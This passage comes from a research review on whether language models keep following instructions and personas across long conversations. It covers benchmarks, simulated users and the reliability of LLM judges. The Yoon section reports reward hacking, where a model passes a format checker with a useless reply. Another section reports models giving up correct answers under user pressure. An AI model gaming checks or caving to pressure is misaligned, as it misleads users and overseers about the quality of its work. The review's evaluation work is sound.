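Drift began early and then mostly stayed level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than early. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as text from the real one. This pattern looks more like a model adjusting its manner as soon as it sees real work in its context than like guidance wearing away. The size of the effect is uncertain,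 because the average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.17 with the main judge and −0.12 with another.

The researchers tested several reminders on Sonnet 5. In this subset of ten sessions, its average score was 1.54 with no reminder. Stating an instruction before the session and again just before the question raised the average to 2.99, almost the maximum. However, the instruction included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which comes close to dictating the answers. A similarly structured exchange about converting units raised the score to 2.00, so about a third of the gain may come from any short, orderly exchange.

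On a separate test of strict output formats, the model passed 82.1% of the time with no reminder or unit-conversion exchange, 89.4% with the unit-conversion exchange, and 90.2% with a real reminder, so the reminder's content seems to have made no difference on this test.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

A model that breaks a rule may have lost track of it, or may know the rule and break it anyway. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguished these cases. In their test, the user stated one rule at the start, such as a fixed number of bullet points, and never repeated it. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, they made two copies of the conversation. They continued one with the next request and used the other to ask the model to restate the rule.

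Averaged over seven models, the success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed and GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 98.4% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In 70 of the 79, the model could state the rule correctly. This pattern held without Gemini, as the other models could state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

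Zhu and Yuan describe this as a collapse, in which the model remembers a rule but stops following it, but their results don't really establish that. They took no measurement at the first turn, so a model that fails at turn 3 may never have followed the rule. A reply also had to answer the request well to count as a success, so some failures may be poor answers that still followed the rule.

A follow-up on the six models other than Gemini suggests that they broke rules because the rules were hard to follow. At turn 50 the models could state every numerical rule but obeyed only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. Models often count badly in short conversations too. When the researchers restated the broken rule, Gemini recovered fully in only 53.2% of cases, which also fits a hard rule better than a faded one.

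### The case that drift settles

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift rises to a certain level and stays there. Many people instead expect it to grow for as long as a conversation lasts, because errors build on each other and the original instruction becomes a smaller part of the context.

They compare the tested model with GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference because it is strong and sees the original goal. Both read the same conversation, and the researchers measure how far the tested model's next-token probabilities q differ from GPT-4.1's probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

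$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

Their model of how this changes from turn to turn is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here g is the systematic change, η is random variation within fixed limits, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. Divergence settles at a stable level if g is positive below that level and negative above it. g could behave this way because the system prompt and the user's goal remain in the context, where the model can still use them. Suppose the stable level is 10 and each turn closes half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, divergence rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.4, then levels off near 10. A reminder lowers divergence for a while, and regular reminders lower the level at which it settles.

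In one experiment, the system prompt required three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user kept asking for something chattier. Divergence fluctuated over eight turns without growing. To look for the pull, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes, with intercept a and slope b:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

A negative slope means high values tend to be followed by decreases, and the estimated resting level is −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, the slope was −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variation.

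The numbers would be almost the same if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one simply because most values are lower. The expected slope would be exactly −1, and the line would explain 50% of the variation. The fit is therefore consistent with a stable average but gives no evidence that anything pulls the divergence back to it. Each line also seems to rest on only seven points, the changes between eight turns, and a short series tends to produce a negative slope even when the values follow a random walk.

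The evidence on reminders is mixed too. When the tested model played the customer in simulated customer-service conversations, reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's ratings. In the bullet-point task, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent decrease.

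### Do the falling curves level off?

A falling curve doesn't contradict Dongre and colleagues, because a process that settles also changes quickly at first. The eight rounds in Li's experiment are too few to tell the two accounts apart. Longer or more closely spaced measurements are more useful, and several level off. Ding's gap appears within the first steps and then stops growing, and Zhu and Yuan's averages are flat from turn 3. In Kruthof's research-planning conversations, adherence to the requirements levelled off after the second turn, even though the plans kept getting more complex.

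Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. Whatever the topic, each model's replies ended up in their own limited region of a text-similarity map. When different models debated, some shifted their partners' style towards their own, much as Li's chatbots had picked up each other's instructions.

Scores do not always level off after an early drop. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which scores answers to patients' successive medical questions, GPT-4o dropped from 58.2 to 50.2 after the first answer and then held steady, while a Llama model declined at every turn. Only 40 of the 238 conversations lasted to the final turn measured, so the last scores come from a small and possibly unusual group. The scores also measure answer quality, not how well the models followed a system prompt.

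The more important question is where a curve levels off. In the persona study, replies moved towards those of a model with no persona. Drift of that kind has a limit, since a model can't lose more of its persona than all of it, and by then the guidance has no effect. A stable score is reassuring only if it stays well above the score without guidance. If S is the score at turn t and S₀ is the score of the same model at that turn with no system prompt, the share of the effect that remains is

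$$\frac{S_t - S_{0,t}}{S_1 - S_{0,1}}$$

A model assigned a tutor persona might score 90 at first and 60 later. Half the persona's effect remains if the model without the persona scores 30 throughout, but none remains if it also scores 60 by then. Only Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a control that allows this calculation for an assigned persona.

### What each measure captures

| Measure | Where it appears | What it captures | What it can miss |
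|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Li and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, Zhu and Yuan | Whether a reply meets a stated rule | Changes of manner that break no rule |
| Ratings of style | Luz de Araujo and colleagues, Ding and colleagues | How a reply sounds | Broken rules in replies that sound right |
| Personality questionnaire | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | How the model describes its character when asked | How it behaves when nobody asks |
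| Divergence from a reference model | Dongre and colleagues | How differently two models would continue the same text | Any loss that both models share |

These measures can disagree about the same model. Claude Opus 4.1 had no drift gap in Ding's main test, which rated style. But when the researchers asked it for a single command with no introduction, it broke that format 17.5 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler, and its typical reply was at least seven times as long.

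Questioning a model about its persona can also give different results from observing its conversation. Leins and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that models keep giving answers that fit the persona when questioned directly, while the same traits fade from their unprompted conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) used both kinds of assessment with ADHD personas. Models probably keep answering in persona because the description is still in the prompt and a direct question leads them to use it. Similarly, Zhu and Yuan's models could restate rules they were breaking. Questionnaire answers did change in *Persistent Personas?*, but over far longer dialogues.

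Divergence from GPT-4.1 is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. It is large from the first turn because different models write differently even when both follow the instructions. If both models later dropped the formal tone, divergence might stay the same even though compliance had fallen.

### Losing guidance or adapting to the user

Drift scores usually count any departure from the starting behaviour as a loss, but users want some departures. In Dongre's bullet-point task, a chattier reply breaks the system prompt but satisfies the user's latest request. That reply is a failure if a company set the formal tone as a fixed requirement, but a good response if the user chose the tone and then changed their mind. The divergence would be the same in both cases.

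SysBench handles this by giving the system prompt priority over the user's messages. By this standard, the tutor that starts giving answers fails even if the student asked for them. About a fifth of the benchmark's user messages conflict with the system prompt. GPT-4o gave fully compliant replies to 71.4% of these messages, compared with 77.8% of the others.

Ding's results are harder to judge. Nobody had told the models to deny having preferences, and a programmer may well enjoy a direct answer about Python. But a long explanation around what should be a single command may break software that expects only the command. Calling both behaviors drift obscures the fact that only the second is clearly harmful.

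A fairer test would run each conversation twice, once with a user who asks for the change and once with a user who never mentions it. Any change in the second version would be unrequested. Li's probes come close to the second version, since a question about London gives a model no reason to stop using French.

The distinction also matters for reminders, which can hold a model to outdated guidance. In a small test of 35 cases, Zhu and Yuan kept restating a rule that the user had since changed, and the models followed the old version 74.3% of the time. When the researchers updated the reminder, that rate fell to zero.

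## Tests written by people, and how well simulated users stand in for them

In most of the experiments on rules and personas, the user's messages came from scripts or other language models. Real users are less orderly. They mention an allergy in passing, ask to go back to an earlier draft, or object to a correct answer. To cover such behaviour, some researchers have people write or edit the test conversations, and others check how closely simulated users resemble real ones. The models tested are again all fine-tuned.

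### MultiChallenge

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models on 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Every model received the same fixed history and was scored only on its reply to the last message.

| Category | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | A user planning a children's film festival rules out films rated 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. |
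| Inference memory | 113 | A user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for desserts to make for her. |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | After several changes to a schedule, a user refers to the plan as it was before the workshop's ending time moved. |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has told the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that only choosing a book is left. |

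The first category is the closest to a test of persistence, because the user says at the start that the rule applies throughout.

Language models drafted most of this text. One planned a conversation meant to make an assistant fail, another wrote the user's messages, and one of the six tested models, picked at random, wrote the replies. Trained annotators then edited the result, changing about a quarter of the text. Editing took them 74 minutes per conversation on average, compared with 154 minutes to write one themselves. A conversation was kept only if at least three of the six models failed it.

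When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.4%, followed by o1-preview at 37.2%, while GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues stress that every model scored below 50%, but this is partly because they selected only conversations that at least three of six models failed, so the six couldn't average more than 50%. Their average was about 23%, so the conversations were harder than the rule required. The scores still don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

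### Why each conversation has its own question

A program can't score most of these replies, because there is no single correct answer. The researchers first had a language model judge each reply, given the whole conversation and the criteria for passing. Its verdicts matched those of human raters only 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The raters had failed about 77% of the replies, so the model must have passed more than half of the bad ones. It probably missed the same details as the models it was judging.

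For the final test, the annotators therefore wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation that a judge could answer from the last reply alone. For the desserts, it asks whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The annotator has already done the difficult part, which is noticing that the allergy matters. With these rubrics, the judge agreed with people 93% of the time. (A judge that failed every reply would have reached about 77%, so that is the fairer baseline.)

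A rubric this narrow also has drawbacks. The user in the dessert example asked for full ingredient lists, but a nut-free reply without them would still pass. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also had to leave out conversations whose question was too hard for the judge.

People seem to benefit from precise questions too. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, clinicians barely agreed when they labelled conversations turn by turn (0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but their agreement rose to 0.64 when they used rubrics for the final reply.

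A test can have unfair questions even when its judge agrees closely with people. A year after the release, *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) revised 54 of the conversations or their rubrics, about a fifth of the test. In some cases, several different replies could reasonably have counted as correct. The update also switched to a newer judge, which raised agreement with people by more than five percentage points.

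### Current MultiChallenge scores

In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the revised test with 65.7%. That spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.4% and Muse Spark 75.5% on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, both above the 66% that Gupta and Siegel had raised in March as a possible soft ceiling for current methods. In Scale Labs' latest ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol is first with 82.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The best score has roughly doubled since the test's release, although the new judge and revised items make the comparison inexact.

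Gupta and Siegel found that models had improved most at remembering instructions and user details. Versioned editing remained the hardest category, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. This fits the experiments with split instructions, where models did worst when new information required them to revise an earlier answer.

Typed conversations may also be easier than spoken ones. Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* uses only recordings of human speech, with hesitations, interruptions and background noise. Gemini 4 Argon scores 58.4% on it, about 20 points below its score on the written test. The two tests contain different conversations, and the spoken one also requires the model to understand speech, so the gap can't be attributed to untidy phrasing alone.

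### Hy-MultiTurn

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on failures in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. The researchers identified six recurring kinds of failure and built 209 new dialogues around them, all in Chinese and between 12 and 76 turns long. None of the dialogues contains real users' text. The researchers added irrelevant turns to make the important details harder to track.

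The score below is the share of requirements a model met, weighted by importance. In three of the dimensions, a reply that gets the central point wrong scores zero.

| Dimension | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | The user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers. The model must leave out lilies and other plants that are toxic to cats. | 71.2 (GPT-5.5) |
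| Precise execution | The model must write a recipe that follows dozens of format rules the user has added and changed. | 87.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Constraint synthesis | The user changes some prices, then reverses a change, and asks for the final price list. | 90.0 (Grok 4.5) |
| Object localization | The model must pick out the plants that match a combined condition on type and location. | 95.2 (Grok 4.5) |
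| Action suppression | The user asks for a plan to quarantine a batch of medicine, although none of the agreed triggers has occurred. | 64.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Reference resolution | "It" refers to a kind of support ticket discussed over 20 turns earlier, not the one just mentioned. | 78.0 (Grok 4.5) |

Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 77.2 and Grok 4.5 scored 75.8, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. This measure is strict, because a dialogue averages about 30 requirements and a single slip counts as a failure. Ye and colleagues argue that this strictness suits professional work, where one wrong amount means a person has to correct the reply. They also chose the 209 dialogues from 1,340 candidates, partly for difficulty, so the low scores again reflect selection as well as ability. The test predates the strongest models of late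 2026.

Unlike on the other dimensions, all 22 model configurations scored between 49.8 and 64.8 on action suppression. Turning on reasoning helped least there, so models probably don't usually fail because they forget the condition. They may instead produce what the user asks for because they are trained to be helpful. The same problem could occur with a system prompt instruction such as "never do this unless", even in a short conversation.

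The researchers also compared histories with and without the assistant's earlier replies. Keeping the replies helped models recall details like the cat but made it harder for them to track changing values. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old price that its earlier replies had repeated. Deleting replies had similarly mixed effects in the split-instruction experiments.

### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

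A fixed test gives every model the same conversations, and other researchers can rerun it. But developers can train on public conversations such as MultiChallenge's, and new models may no longer make the mistakes the test was built around.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly models can saturate a benchmark. It used 73 conversations from MT-Bench-101, published in February 2024, in which the user tells the model that its correct answer is wrong. Mistral 7B abandoned its correct answer in 20.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models did so in 0% to 1.4%. Models released within a year of the benchmark had saturated this part of it.

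The newer models still had the weakness. The researchers trained a small model to play the user, rewarding it when the other model backed down. When it could write two messages, the small model got the largest Qwen3 model to back down in 20.6% of conversations and Llama in 51.6%. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the 2021 Australian Open champion, then apologised and agreed that it was Alexander Zverev.

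The evidence for saturation comes from one kind of failure and from fairly small models. On 20 MultiChallenge items about users' preferences, the fixed conversations made the three smallest models fail 35% to 40% of the time, more often than the trained simulated user did. They made the two larger models fail only once in 20, less often than the trained user did. Fixed items can therefore go out of date at different rates for different models.

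Adaptive testing has its own drawbacks. It takes a few thousand queries to each model, and the trained user tends to settle on one trick, such as angrily accusing the model of a mistake. Each model also faces different messages, which makes rankings harder to interpret. Because the trained user is looking for failures, its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

Live voting avoids some of these problems. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a service where unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries get free access to leading models and vote on them. Their requests keep changing, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set. But nobody can repeat the conversations exactly, and a vote doesn't show which of the user's rules the losing reply broke.

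A fresh fixed test is still the most practical way to measure persistence or relapse, because scoring requires knowing which rules are in force. People can also still write difficult ones, such as ComplexIF by Xu and colleagues.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Unlike a fixed test, a simulated user can respond to the model's replies, and it costs far less than a person. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users lead to the same conclusions as people about which assistants are good. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine models. In 450 of these, the model tutored a person through a maths problem, and in the other 459 they wrote an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing together. The conversations averaged about seven turns and lasted over 20 minutes, and people rated each one from 1 to 10.

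GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks with the same models. In a separate role, it also rated how well the assistant had done. The researchers divided each task's results into 27 groups, one for each model at each level of difficulty or for each type of document. They ranked the groups by people's ratings and again by the simulated ratings, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

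$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The simulated user reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents with a basic prompt that let it reason before each message. It wrote politely and at length, like an assistant. Its tutoring messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people's.

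Dou and colleagues then gave it profiles extracted from the real conversations. A profile could include what the person knew, what they wanted in the document, how they wrote, and how they reacted to the assistant. This raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the full profile worked best. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

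A correlation of 0.7 is useful but leaves a lot of room for error. With 27 groups, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85, and the profiles were the best of several that the researchers tried on the same data. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater, GPT-4o. When it rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents, so even a perfect imitation of the users would not have reached 1.

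The method is also better at finding weak models than at ranking good ones. In a later comparison of 18 assistants on document writing, 17 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Differences that small would be little help in judging whether one leading model holds a tone slightly longer than another.

### Training assistants against simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulated users by a more practical standard: whether people preferred the assistants trained with them. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each against a different simulated user. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time.

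One simulated user was an ordinary chat model told to play a person. The other was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people wrote to chatbots. The table's middle columns give language-model judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with each simulated user.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
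| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained against role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained against fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training an assistant against the role-playing user raised its score with that user by 20 points, but people didn't prefer the trained assistant to the original. A researcher who tested only with the role-playing user would have concluded that this assistant was as good as a second one, trained against the fine-tuned user. In a direct comparison, people chose the second assistant 57.3% of the time.

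The assistants were trained on scores from the same judges that evaluated them, which may account for some of the gains that people didn't notice. It can't explain the difference between the two trained assistants, because both had the same judges. Adding personas to the role-playing user helped on a separate benchmark but didn't close the gap, much as profiles helped in SimulatorArena without giving full agreement. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant.

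Even the better assistant showed no significant change on that benchmark in keeping to a requested length or format, and some people in the study found it too wordy when they wanted something short. More realistic practice seems to have improved how the model worked with people more than how strictly it followed their instructions.

### Simulated customers

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, asked people whether simulated conversations looked real. They fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and the researchers turned the 333 votes into chess-style ratings.

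Real conversations scored 1111 for realism, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 1103, a difference too small to distinguish them. GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, came last with 845. When GPT-4o-mini served as the judge, however, it gave its own conversations the highest scores for the customer's coherence, above the real ones. A researcher who relied on that judge might have chosen the least realistic simulated customer.

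Each model played both the customer and the support agent, so some of GPT-4o-mini's low rating may be due to the way it played the agent. A program trained to tell the Qwen conversations from real ones was right 97.7% of the time, so they differ in ways that the volunteers didn't notice. Nobody knows whether those differences would affect a test of an assistant.

GPT-4o-mini's unrealistic manner probably mattered less in the original split-instruction experiment, where it mostly passed on prepared pieces of information, than it would in an open conversation.

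### Which findings rest on real users

| Finding | Source of the user's messages |
|---|---|
| Prompted base models fall further behind on a second turn | Questions written by researchers |
| Models lose accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces | A language model |
| Rules become harder to follow as they accumulate, and small models may keep obeying withdrawn ones | Scripts and language models, with SEQUOR taking its rules from real chats |
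| Assigned personas fade | Mostly language models |
| Models change their manner during coding work | Real coding sessions, followed by researchers' test questions |
| Models carry over unhelpful details from their own earlier replies | Real conversations |

There is little direct evidence from real users. Participants in SimulatorArena and in Suh's study had real conversations, but they rated general quality and didn't record whether the model was still following a standing rule. In the URIAL study, people judged prompted base models only on single replies. There seems to be no published experiment in which people set their own rules, talk to a model for many turns and mark when it stops following them.

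How much this matters depends on the finding. A reply that breaks a word limit does so no matter who wrote the previous message, so evidence that models can break such rules is fairly safe. How often they break them is less certain. In Suh's study, all the assistants, including the original one, scored lower with the more realistic simulated user, which suggests that cooperative simulated users make models look better than they are. Scripted tests may have the opposite effect, because a real user who sees a broken rule can restate the rule, and most scripts never do.

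The persona results depend more on how closely simulated users resemble people, because chatbots in those experiments partly picked up the style of whoever they were talking to. A model that receives 90 polite words from another model at every turn may drift differently from one that receives 16 hurried words from a student.

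## How replies are scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Errors in scoring a model's replies can be as large as the differences researchers want to measure. These errors can affect tests of both prompted base models and fine-tuned models, but nearly all the checks of judges described here used replies from fine-tuned models. Nobody seems to have checked how well judges apply individual rules to the replies of prompted base models.

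### Four ways to score a reply

| Method | What it can decide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checker | Whether a reply meets a rule that a program can measure, such as a word limit | It can pass a useless reply, or fail a good one over a stray symbol |
| Numerical rating | How good a reply is overall | Judges use the scale differently, and one number doesn't show which rule a reply broke |
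| Pairwise preference | Which of two replies is better | Both may be bad, and length or order can sway the judge |
| Rubric | Whether a reply meets one written requirement | The judge can misapply it, and the score ignores whatever the rubric leaves out |

Suppose a user bans bullet points, and the model later gives a clear, accurate answer in bullets. A checker fails the reply, and so does a judge with the rubric "Does the reply avoid bullets?" A judge rating overall quality might give it 9 out of 10, and a judge comparing two replies might prefer it to a duller one without bullets. These scores are all valid because they measure different things. Measuring persistence requires a checker or a rubric, while a rating or comparison helps show whether the answer is still useful.

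### Passing the checker without answering the user

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useless reply that passes. The user asked a question and required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the checker. Without the five-number rule, the same model had given a proper explanation. Three judge models rated that explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the five-number reply 2.00.

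Among leading models on IFBench, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers, according to the same three judges. The models with the highest constraint scores also lost the most quality when the user added a rule.

Training on checker scores makes the problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues trained five small models this way, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Adding a bonus to the reward for replies that were still fairly probable given the request alone raised the IFBench score only to 34.6 but kept quality at 4.59. Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen a similar trade-off between score and quality.

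Checkers can also fail good replies because of stray symbols or introductions, a problem that IFEval's loose scoring addresses. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes another remedy, telling models to put the answer between two tags so that the checker ignores everything else. Gemini Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, and when it didn't, the checker checked its whole output.

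Scores can also depend on the version of the checker. When Xu and colleagues updated their checking programs to match the latest IFBench code, the reference replies for three ComplexIF tasks no longer passed. The team kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model.

A very low pass rate can mean that the checker is broken or that the rule is very hard. One ComplexIF rule requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with A to Z in order. Twelve models failed all 369 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 4 of 31, so the rule was just very hard.

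### How judge errors change a score

Canaverde and colleagues needed a language model to judge SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations because no simple program can check a rule like "All responses must be snarky." To choose a judge, they paired 500 rules with 500 requests. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one reply meant to follow the rule and another meant to break it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, accepted 88.3% of the replies meant to follow the rule and 0.7% of those meant to break it.

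Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for what such errors do to a score. Let θ be the true share of compliant replies, q₁ the share of compliant replies that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of violations that it doesn't accept. The expected score p is

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If a model actually complies 80% of the time, SEQUOR's judge would score it at about 71% (0.883 × 0.80 + 0.007 × 0.20 = 0.708).

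A turn in SEQUOR succeeds only if the reply meets every rule in force. If the judge's errors are independent, a reply that meets three rules passes all three checks about 69% of the time (0.883³). If the judge tends to make its errors on the same replies, the figure would be closer to 88%.

These errors mainly lower SEQUOR's curves overall, rather than explain why they fall. If true compliance with one rule dropped from 95% to 65%, the measured score would drop from 84% to 58%, so the curve would be lower throughout but fall by 26 points instead of 30. A steady judge error can't create a decline when the number of rules stays the same.

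Judge errors can lower scores further as the number of rules grows. In SEQUOR's conversations where the user adds rules over time, a model that never broke a rule would score about 88% with one rule and 69% with three. The judge could therefore account for up to 19 points of the fall in scores in these conversations. The average fall was 63%, so most of it must have another cause.

The 88.3% figure may understate how often the judge accepts compliant replies. Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the test replies by hand, and even a strong model sometimes breaks a rule it was told to follow. If 5% of the replies labelled compliant actually broke their rule and the judge rejected them, then the judge accepted about 93% of the replies that did comply. True compliance of 80% would then be scored as about 74%.

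The 0.7% may be too low as well, because a model told to break a rule probably breaks it plainly, while a model that slips at turn 40 may break it only slightly. The judge read only the reply and the rule, so, like a checker, it couldn't penalise a reply that ignored the user's question.

### RubricEval and judging one requirement at a time

MultiChallenge's judge became much more reliable once people wrote a precise question for it to answer about each conversation, but most rubrics are less carefully fitted to the judge. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 cases from existing benchmarks, including SysBench. In each case, a judge read an instruction, a model's reply and one requirement, and decided whether the reply met that requirement. The errors in the replies occurred naturally rather than being planted by the researchers.

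The labels came mostly from other language models. Four models judged each reply against its full list of requirements, and the researchers discarded every case where all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining requirements one at a time, and the cases where they now agreed became the "easy" set. Two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the cases where those two agreed became the "hard" set.

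The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that replies met and its accuracy on those they didn't, so guessing gives 50.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

These figures don't show how often judges are wrong in ordinary use, because the selection removed the easy cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set, which puts it at a disadvantage, while o3 helped decide the correct answers. Errors in the labels also limit the scores. On a separate set labelled by people, the same two-model review was right in 85.4% of disputed cases, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85 on the hard set.

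As a judge, GPT-4o scored 49.5 on the hard cases involving system prompts, no better than guessing. The figure of more than 94% for its agreement with people on SysBench can still be right if hard cases are rare there, but models that differ only on hard cases would be difficult to rank using GPT-4o.

The choice of judge can change a score more than most of the effects in earlier sections. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B, giving each judge the full list of requirements and asking for no reasoning. The replies scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked one requirement per call and reasoned before answering, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. On a sample of the benchmark, the same two changes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge from 63.4 to 82.2.

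Newer judges do better, even on long texts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,458 human-labeled cases from research reports and coding sessions. The coding sessions averaged about 49,000 tokens, as long as many extended conversations. The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7, and the annotators averaged 94.5 against the final labels. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, and the annotators averaged 90.5.

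A judge's reliability still depends on how researchers use it. On coding sessions, every judge tested got worse when it had to check four or five requirements at once, often by more than ten points. The same prompt may also affect judges differently. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### CompliBench and finding breaches in dialogues

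RubricEval gives the judge one requirement to check. *COMPLIBENCH*, by Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), gives the judge a customer-service dialogue and a document of guidelines. For each of the agent's turns, the judge must decide which guideline applies and whether the agent broke it. The 318 dialogues concern airlines, health care and insurance, and average 16.6 turns and 3.7 breaches.

To plant a breach, the researchers secretly changed one of the agent's guidelines. For example, an agent that should transfer a caller to a person might continue the conversation instead. They kept a change only if one judge model confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed and another failed to notice the breach. These are the percentages for the health-care dialogues, averaged over four runs:

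| Judge | Compliant turns fully correct | Breaches found | Whole dialogue correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 57.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 77.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4 | 94.8 | 57.1 |

GPT-5 missed more than a fifth of the breaches. Yang and colleagues examined its errors by hand and found that most came from matching a turn to the wrong guideline. GPT-5 was also sometimes too strict on compliant turns and too lenient on breaches. In one case, it faulted an agent for promising to send a link through "this call channel" because the guideline's wording was "your selected contact channel", even though the agent had said earlier in the call that the call was the only channel available.

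SEQUOR's judge had the opposite weakness, rejecting many compliant replies but almost never accepting a violation. The two tests used different judges and different kinds of violation. SEQUOR's violations were deliberate and probably obvious, whereas CompliBench kept only those that another judge had missed. Error rates from one test therefore can't be used to correct scores from another.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,400 airline examples raised the share of whole health-care dialogues it judged correctly from 1.8% to 45.7%. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the model might do less well on breaches in real calls.

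### RankJudge and comparing whole conversations

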